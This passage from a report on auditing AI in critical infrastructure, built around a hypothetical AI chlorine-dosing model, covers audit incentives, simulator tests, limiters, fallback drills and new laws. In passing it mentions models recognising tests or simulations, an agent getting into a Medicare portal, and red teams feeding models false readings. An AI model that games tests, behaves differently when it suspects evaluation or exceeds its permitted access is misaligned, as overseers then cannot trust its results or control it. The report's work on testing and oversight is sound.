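About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the new system also polluted less than plants in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. Part of the difference came from a few extremely high readings at plants in the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

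This pattern matches how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where its inspectors measured pollution at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 50% above the limit. A plant that moderately exceeded the limit therefore faced little risk from an honest audit.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They introduced most of the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests those payments helped on their own. The researchers also warn that the effect could fade over time, for instance if auditors started colluding with the people who checked them.

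### From factories to security certificates

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second person could repeat the measurement. A second auditor could also check whether a dismissed employee's badge still opens the control-room door. To check the voltage agent, the auditor could run hidden test cases with faulty sensors and compare its failure rate with the first audit's. But if both auditors only ask whether the utility has an AI policy, they will agree without learning anything about the agent.

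The plants' response would be harder to reproduce, because the regulator was willing to cut off electricity to the dirtiest plants, and no regulator can easily close a town's only water company. Where the guidance on AI is voluntary, an honest audit report may have no consequences.

Under NERC, as under the Gujarat reform, operators neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly. Missing criteria and auditors' lack of technical knowledge are therefore more urgent problems for NERC than the choice of auditor. Routine back-checks could still help. If FERC compared its own findings with the regional body's earlier findings at the same operators, it would learn how much the first audit had missed. Assigning new auditors every year would have a drawback, because it takes time to learn how a particular control system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where getting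 to know a client takes a lot of work.

Evidence from security certification is weaker. Companies generally hire their own assessors under the payment card standard, and Target passed its assessment two months before its data theft. The assessor may have been lenient, but the standard may instead have been too weak, or something may have changed in those two months. The cloud vendors that advertised their services as CIP compliant despite FERC staff's doubts show that a claim of compliance helps to sell a product. But those claims were advertising, not an auditor's verdict. The outside review of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is closer to an AI audit. OpenAI set terms that limited the researchers to about a week of events, so it could narrow the review without influencing what they wrote.

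Credit ratings may be a better guide to AI audits than factory emissions audits are, because raters also have to judge the chance of a rare failure. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The comparison wasn't randomised, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the factory experiment, but it suggests that expert judgement can favour the client even when no one invents a measurement.

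### The audit as a cost to cut

Audits cost operators money even when they find nothing. PolicyRisk, summarising a notice from FERC (2026), puts the paperwork for the CIP standards at 833,369 hours and about $64.4 million a year across 1,492 American organisations, an average of 559 hours and $43,000 each. At the same hourly rate, the company that spent 2,000 hours gathering evidence would have paid about $155,000.

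A fixed checklist keeps audit costs predictable. The operator can reuse last year's evidence, and the auditor can plan the work in advance and defend the result if someone disputes it. Reusing evidence is a sensible way to save money on a firewall that seldom changes, but when a vendor replaces an AI model every month, it saves money only by leaving the current model untested.

A company can save money by narrowing an audit's scope. Suppose testing a pumping model under realistic faults costs $150,000, and the company can get the same certificate without the tests. A manager would have to justify the expense of ordering them, but may never have to explain leaving them out. The tests might also reveal a problem that costs much more to fix, which gives the company another reason not to order them.

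Operators can also use AI to prepare audit documents. *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (Muth and Margraf, 2026) presents a system that generates them from a plain-language description of a plant. A language model first extracts a list of the plant's equipment and software. The system then looks these up in official databases of known vulnerabilities, works out possible attack paths and countermeasures, and writes a security plan and an assessment report in a standard machine-readable format. It does not scan the plant's network, so it poses no risk to old controllers.

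Muth and Margraf tested the system five times on a fictional water utility. It found 90% of the known vulnerabilities it should have found. None of the database entries were made up, because the system retrieved them from the official sources instead of having the language model write them. But 12.5% of what the language model extracted from the description was wrong. Because of these mistakes, 8.5% of the results were false positives, which were real vulnerabilities unrelated to the utility.

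The documents may therefore cite an official source for every vulnerability and still describe the wrong plant. Muth and Margraf consider this better than errors scattered throughout the report, because staff usually know their own equipment and can quickly correct the equipment list. That is a good argument if staff check the list, but a company that bought the system to save time may be tempted to skip the check.

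Staff also have more reason to correct some mistakes than others. If the system lists a controller that does not exist, they will probably remove it to avoid having to produce evidence for it, but if it leaves out a real one, they have less work to do. Over several audits, the list could become shorter than the plant's actual inventory without anyone deliberately hiding anything. An auditor who used another AI tool to read the documents would start from the same list, so somebody would still have to walk through the plant and check the list against the equipment.

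### When incentives favour safety

Many failures hurt the operator first, which gives it good reason to watch for them itself. The water company would gain nothing from automating if it bore $200 million of the $500 million in damage, because its expected loss, 1% of $200 million, would equal the $2 million saving. If it bore more than that 40% share, it would reject the automation without any audit. Operators probably bear at least 40% of the damage when a generator burns out or a pump seizes, since they own the equipment and lose the revenue. Their incentive to prevent damage is weakest when the damage falls mostly on the public, as with contaminated water or a long blackout.

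Insurers can add pressure to reduce risk, but only for the losses they cover. Suppose an insurer covers $40 million of the water company's $50 million loss. If the premium doesn't account for the AI, the company's own expected loss falls to $100,000 a year and automation becomes more attractive. If the insurer raises the premium by its expected payout of $400,000 a year, that added incentive disappears. The insurer may also demand tests before it offers cover. But the limiter that costs $1 million a year would save the company and the insurer only $450,000 a year together, so neither would insist on it. If the company had to insure the full $500 million, the insurer would have a reason to require the limiter.

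Large customers can demand more from an operator than households can. A data centre owner can require tests of the operator's AI in its supply contract and may threaten to generate its own power, whereas a household can't switch to another water main. Even large customers often ask only for a certificate, though, because reading one costs far less than testing a control system. Unless they check what the certificate covers, the operator can satisfy them with a narrow audit.

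Automation can also make infrastructure safer, in which case a slow or heavy audit does harm. In a modified version of the example, tired night-shift staff have a 1.5% chance each year of causing a $500 million failure, and the AI system reduces this chance to 1%. Society then gains an expected $2.5 million a year from fewer failures, in addition to the $2 million annual saving. If the audit delays the system by six months, the expected loss to society is $2.25 million. An auditor who considers only whether the AI can fail, and not how often the staff fail, would see this delay as cautious.

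Documentation also takes time. The opinion piece from Energy Central estimates that deploying a network monitoring tool takes six to twelve months and training the staff another six. It gives no data, but if the estimate is roughly right, adding a long approval process would leave the network without the tool for well over a year. If a utility has only two people who understand its control network and both spend a month collecting screenshots for an audit, nobody may be watching the network that month.

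## Audit designs that could close the gaps

An operator willing to pay for an AI audit would have trouble working out what to ask for. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that the field has no agreed procedures for auditing AI security. Standards have multiplied, but regulators have few practical ways to verify compliance, and reliable tests do not yet exist for many attacks specific to AI.

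The agenda draws on a workshop and interviews with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. Participants ranked audit protocols seventh in importance but not among the ten most cost-effective priorities. Specifications for red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and audits, and a fourth co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. The paper discloses this, and RAND, the research organisation behind much of it, asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The claim that procedures are missing is easier to trust than the ranking of remedies, because anyone could refute the claim by producing a procedure.

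In a hypothetical water plant, an AI model sets the chlorine dose. Every five minutes the model reads the flow, cloudiness, temperature and chlorine level of the water and sends a new speed to the dosing pump. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much can make the water unsafe to drink. A vendor built the model and updates it every month. The plant has passed a security audit that covered passwords, patches and firewalls.

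### An inventory that starts at the equipment

The auditor first has to learn that the model exists. The plant bought it as an optimisation feature of its dosing software, so the asset list may show only a pump controller. In an AI inventory, the plant would record each system's vendor and version, the data it reads, the equipment it can affect and the person responsible for it. Vendors would have to declare any AI in their products, including features they add in an update. The auditor would then compare the inventory with purchase records, vendor declarations and network traffic.

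Operators need such a list because vendors can add AI to approved software with little notice, as the Australian interviews showed. There is less evidence that anyone can keep the list complete. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that would read the records monitoring tools already keep of calls to language models, and add any missing system to the list. The paper estimates that gathering audit evidence by hand typically takes more than 100 person-hours per audit cycle, so automation could save a good deal of time. But the scan would miss the dosing model, which runs inside a vendor's controller and sends nothing to those monitoring tools.

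Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that five separately prepared sector reviews all found organisations adopting AI faster than they could govern it, which is a reason to doubt any inventory. One review described a well-funded programme that could not keep up even with review boards and a single platform for deploying AI.

An auditor can avoid much of this problem by working backwards from the equipment. The plant may have a dozen pumps and valves that could make people ill, and that number rarely changes. For each one, the auditor asks who or what can change its settings, and what information they use. The auditor would find the dosing model in one step, and a chatbot that summarises laboratory results for the shift manager in two. The auditor would miss the chatbot that drafts the company newsletter, but it doesn't affect the equipment.

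ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard that does for AI what ISO 27001 does for information security, would make some of this routine. As Bandara and colleagues describe it, an organisation must keep an inventory of its AI systems, assess their risks, put controls in place and evaluate how well they perform, and can then seek certification. The organisation must also assess how its AI could affect people, so it would find it harder to leave a wrong dose out of its risk assessment than under ISO 27001. However, ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on dosing errors, so a plant could adopt a weak test plan, follow it and pass.

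### Access to logs, settings and the model

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and observe its outputs. White-box access includes the model's internals and training process. Grey-box access falls in between and usually consists of documents and controlled tests. Outside auditors typically get grey-box access, while a developer's own staff have white-box access.

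At the water plant, the auditor would need a log of every decision, with the sensor readings, the model version, the dose it requested, the dose the pump delivered and any intervention by staff. An investigator could then tell whether a bad dose came from the sensor, the model or the pump. At one kilobyte per decision, a year's 105,000 decisions would take up about 105 megabytes, so storage costs are no reason to delete the records after 90 days.

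Most auditors would learn little from the model's internal numbers. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) argue in *Can AI be Auditable?* that people can audit a system they cannot fully explain if records let them trace its data and decisions. Such records are enough to audit past doses, but to learn how the model would respond to new conditions, the auditor needs a working copy to test. White-box access to the internal numbers becomes worthwhile when specialists want to search for inputs that fool the model or check whether the vendor trained it on the test cases.

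Vendors may refuse auditors access in order to protect trade secrets and security. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties, not necessarily auditors, at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The paper recommends vetting reviewers, recording which files each one opens and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room. Gekker and colleagues also accept such precautions, but argue that trade secrets should not limit the scope of an audit when the system is high-risk.

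A water company has the most leverage before it buys the software, when it can make access for auditors a condition of the contract. A small town may not buy enough to insist on this, but a regulator could require the clause for every town, or a group of towns could demand it together.

### Tests away from the live plant

The auditor can test the model without risking a town's drinking water by using a simulator of the plant, connected to the same controller and software. Testers would freeze a chlorine sensor, double the flow, add muddy storm water or delay a reading. A red team would then try to deceive the model with false but plausible readings, or tamper with a vendor update.

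The testers could choose 20 kinds of fault and run 150 representative variations of each. If the model handles all 150 variations of a fault, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 2% on its failure rate for that fault. If each simulated event lasts six hours and the simulator runs 100 times faster than real time, all 3,000 tests would take 180 hours, or about a week on one computer. The plant could therefore repeat them for every monthly update.

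Building the simulator would cost much more than running it. If building it cost $300,000 and 50 customers of the same vendor shared the expense, each would pay $6,000, plus the cost of adapting the simulator to its own tanks and sensors. The adaptation would be necessary because a delay that is harmless in a large tank may matter in a small one.

The laboratory experiments, such as Xia's test of a checker that received false readings, are good evidence that tests like these find problems that don't appear in documents. There is less evidence that red teaming reduces failures at working plants. Gekker and colleagues offer expert opinion in favour of purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together so the defenders learn immediately which attacks they missed. This would be useful training for the plant's staff, but an auditor should keep some attacks secret from them.

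A system can also do well in tests and badly in use. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen's diesel cars, which were built to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A vendor can cause a similar problem without meaning to cheat by tuning its model to faults it knows the auditor will use. Advanced language models may also detect that they are in a simulation, as GPT-6 Astra often suspected.

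To guard against this, the auditor can keep a third of the faults hidden and have the plant run the model in parallel with its existing controls for several months. The model would receive live readings and calculate doses but would not control the pump. Engineers could then compare its behaviour in real conditions with its behaviour in the simulator. The parallel run wouldn't show how the water responds to the model's doses, so the plant should at first let the model control the pump only within narrow limits.

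### Limits and a fallback that staff have practised

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI can cope with uncertainty that can be modelled statistically, but struggles when one failure sets off others or a crisis goes beyond its training. It recommends "bounded autonomy", in which the form of human oversight depends on the task's complexity, the risk and the severity of the consequences. The paper supports this by argument rather than experiment, but the earlier limiter calculation shows how much a separate safeguard can contribute.

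At the water plant, the limit itself needs an audit. Suppose engineers program a limiter to keep the chlorine level above 0.6 milligrams per litre. Disinfection depends on the chlorine concentration multiplied by the contact time, and colder water needs a higher product. If water spends 30 minutes in the tank, the minimum level gives 0.6 × 30, or 18. If the plant needs 15 in summer and 30 in winter, the limiter will work as programmed and still allow dangerously low doses all winter. The auditor has to check the limit with someone who understands water treatment and confirm that the limiter has its own chlorine sensor.

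Holding the last command is often safe for a transformer, but not for a dosing pump. If the pump keeps a fixed speed while the water flow doubles, the concentration of added chlorine halves. The plant should fall back to a conventional program that adds chlorine in proportion to the flow. The auditor can test this by having the AI switched off without warning and timing how long staff take to restore safe dosing. If the town's reservoir holds eight hours of treated water and staff need 40 minutes, the plant has a comfortable margin. The drill can also reveal that the plant relies on a single engineer who knows the manual settings.

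*Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends deliberate tests of this kind. It warns that hospital staff who have lost their manual skills will slow down just when their AI tools fail. *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 report by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a reason to act early. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people who could step in or reverse the change. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with.

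The Carnegie report also points out that AI depends on the infrastructure it helps to run, since data centres need power, water and communications. If the dosing model runs in a distant data centre, a storm could cut the connection just as it washes mud into the river, so the fallback has to work without an outside connection.

Industry groups also support planning for such failures. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, calls for making operational resilience a central aim of American AI security policy. This shows wide support for the idea, but it is not evidence of how much a drill would shorten an outage.

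Drills to test whether staff can run the plant by hand cost far less than keeping enough trained people to do it. Four drills a year with six people for three hours each take 72 hours of staff time, or $4,320 at $60 an hour. Staff can limit the danger of a drill by filling the reservoir first and testing one treatment line at a time. Keeping those trained people could use up most of what the AI saves, which would mean that most of the saving came from giving up the manual fallback.

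### Monitoring between audits

A model that passed its tests in May could fail in November, so an annual audit leaves long gaps. Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating auditing as a continuous statistical problem. The auditor defines a limit the system must respect, then keeps estimating the risk that the system will break it as conditions change.

The definition matters. The same researchers cite the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often, while the developer used the same data to argue that it met a different definition of fairness. The water plant could avoid a similar argument by agreeing with the vendor in advance on which chlorine readings count as failures.

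Suppose laboratory staff take two samples a day, and the vendor promises that no more than 1% will fall outside the agreed range. The plant investigates if three or more of a month's 60 samples do. If the model's failure rate is exactly 1%, the rule will produce a false alarm in about 2% of months, or roughly once every four years. If drift raises the rate to 5%, the rule has a 58% chance of detecting it in the first month and an 83% chance by the end of the second. A rise to 2% would trigger an investigation in only 12% of months, so the plant would need more samples to catch a small decline quickly. These figures assume that one bad sample does not make the next more likely.

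Some changes should prompt a new audit even if no bad samples have appeared. Homewood and colleagues discuss holding reviews after specific events instead of on a fixed schedule. For the water plant, these events could include a new water source, a new sensor, permission to control a second chemical, or the removal of a step in which staff approve doses.

If a model is updated monthly, most updates would need only the automated tests, which take a week of computer time, rather than a full audit. Auditors would return if the new version failed those tests. But a vendor could change the model greatly through a series of updates that each seem unimportant. The auditor should therefore compare each version with the last fully audited one, rather than with the previous month's.

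Closer supervision is possible where the danger justifies it. Gekker and colleagues suggest as a model the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. A town could hardly afford that for one water plant, but an inspector covering ten plants might visit each every two weeks.

### Safety cases

The designs described so far produce separate pieces of evidence. A safety case combines them into a structured argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The operator writes the argument, and the auditor looks for flaws in it. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its rules, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether those rules are good enough. Security audits of infrastructure are mostly compliance reviews. A safety case has to cover every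 serious danger, including those that no standard mentions.

A short version for the water plant might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The plant knows everything that can change the dose | A search backwards from the pump | A remote connection that the vendor never declared |
| The model handles foreseeable faults | 3,000 simulated events, some of them hidden from the vendor | Repeated failures when a sensor sticks |
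| The limiter stops harmful doses | Tests at summer and winter temperatures | The limiter and the model use the same chlorine sensor |
| Staff can take over in time | Unannounced drills | Restoring safe dosing takes longer than the reservoir lasts |
| The evidence still applies | Laboratory samples and new tests after each update | The plant runs a version that nobody tested |

Suppose the auditor's only finding is that the limiter and the model share a sensor. The plant would satisfy four out of five items on a checklist, but in the safety case the shared sensor undermines the whole argument, so the plant can't claim the system is safe. It would have to buy a second sensor before letting the model control the pump.

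Regulators of nuclear power, railways and offshore oil have used safety cases for decades. It is hard to tell how many accidents safety cases have prevented, because those industries introduced other reforms too. A safety case can also become a formality. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that its safety case had been a paperwork exercise that missed the danger. The people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long.

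An outside reviewer who gets credit for finding flaws can reduce this risk but not remove it. Someone who understands both the plant and the model must also spend weeks or months writing the case. Requiring a case makes sense for AI that can make people ill, but not for every program in the inventory.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

None of these designs will help much if the auditor wants to please the plant's operator. The Gujarat reform sharply reduced false reports, and a water regulator could copy it by choosing the auditor, paying the auditor from a levy on all plants, and sending a second team to repeat some of the simulator tests. Gekker and colleagues recommend similar safeguards, including rotation of auditors, a ban on selling advice to the companies they audit, and government spot checks.

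Suppose a regulator oversees 500 water treatment plants that together serve ten million people, and each plant needs a $60,000 audit every three years. The audits would cost $10 million a year, or $1 per person. If a team can complete eight audits a year, the regulator needs about 21 teams. The teams may be harder to find than the money, since each would need to understand water treatment, control systems and machine learning.

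Homewood and colleagues address a similar shortage in their proposals for AI developers by suggesting that a large accounting firm work with specialists in testing AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements, including on auditors' competence, for the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. This should make it harder for a firm with no knowledge of AI to issue certificates, but the organisation being certified still chooses and pays its certifier. If qualified auditors remain scarce, the regulator could assign them first to the plants where a failure would hurt the most people.

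### Legal routes in Europe and the United States

Operators have had little legal reason to adopt most of these designs. Four recent measures could change that, but they apply to different organisations.

| Measure | Who it covers | Outside check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Suppliers and users of certain AI in infrastructure | Usually none before the system goes into use | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
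| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Independent audit every year | In force from January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors of AI | State registry with standards for auditors | Signed on 9 September 2026 |
| White House accord | Six technology companies | External auditor | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary |

The EU AI Act comes closest to covering AI in a water plant. As adopted in 2024, the Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must manage risks, govern their data, document the system and design it for logging and human oversight. Operators must supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

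It is unclear whether the dosing model counts as a safety component. The Act's definition includes a component whose failure endangers people's health, which fits the model. But the introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people or equipment and are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A vendor could argue that its model falls outside the category because ordinary dosing is necessary. Under that reading, an alarm that warns of bad water could face stricter rules than the model that caused the problem, which would be odd.

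Under Article 43, suppliers of high-risk AI in infrastructure assess their own compliance. Verma and colleagues appear to be mistaken in writing that notified bodies, the independent assessors that EU countries designate, evaluate these systems. An outside assessor may still be involved if the AI is part of a product that needs one under other EU laws. Authorities can also investigate after the system is on the market, but usually only the supplier checks it beforehand.

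The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, as National Law Review reported. Until then, a European water company can demand the same documents and logs by contract.

Illinois has gone further on independence. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must report its methods and any conflicts of interest or significant departures from the rules. The developer then has 30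 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements, including following its own safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. Levi and colleagues report penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum first penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

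California has concentrated on the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026. The law creates a state registry for AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive, and a companion law, SB 813, sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, describes minimum standards for AI audits conducted under any state statute. A registry could help a water company find a competent auditor, but it gives the company no reason to hire one unless another law or a contract requires an audit.

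The White House accord has the least legal force because no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No water company signed the accord. Public promises can still have some effect, since a company that drops its auditor would have to explain why.

### Between the developer's audit and the operator's

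Suppose the water plant's vendor replaces its model with an agent built around a large language model from one of those six companies. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois may check whether the developer follows its safety framework, and the plant's own auditor will check passwords and patches. Neither has to examine the vendor's decisions about which sensors the agent reads, what instructions it gets and how often it is updated, even though those decisions largely determine whether the dose is right.

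The Illinois law wouldn't apply to the vendor, because it covers only companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The plant's original dosing model might have needed 10¹⁵, which is 100 billion times fewer. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. An incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the model must have helped create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control. An agent that misread a sensor and added too little chlorine wouldn't meet the second condition, even if enough people were harmed to meet the first.

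One company can also know of a flaw that the others never hear about. The developer may know that its language model tends to trust old readings, but the vendor may never ask, and the plant may have no contact with the developer. Gekker and colleagues warn that organisations cannot reliably assess the security of the AI suppliers they depend on. Even a developer that knows whom to warn may be slow to warn them, as OpenAI was after its agent got into the Medicare portal.

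Functional safety offers a partial solution. Under IEC 61508, suppliers of components for safety systems provide a safety manual that states the conditions for using them safely. AI vendors could do the same, listing the faults and conditions they tested, the failures they know of, the language model they use and how they will announce changes. The language model's developer would have to give the vendor similar information. If the manual said the vendor had tested the agent only with water above 5°C, and the plant drew its water from a lake that freezes, an auditor could find the problem by comparing the manual with last winter's temperature records.

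Even with a good manual, an auditor could not tell how many towns rely on the same agent. If 200 plants use it, each auditor sees one plant, and a bad update could reach all 200 on the same night. The Carnegie researchers warned in 2024 about the risks of relying on a handful of large cloud companies, and they now see AI investment concentrated in a few firms too. A regulator that collected the plants' inventories could identify the shared agent and require the vendor to try each update at five plants for a month before sending it to the other 195.
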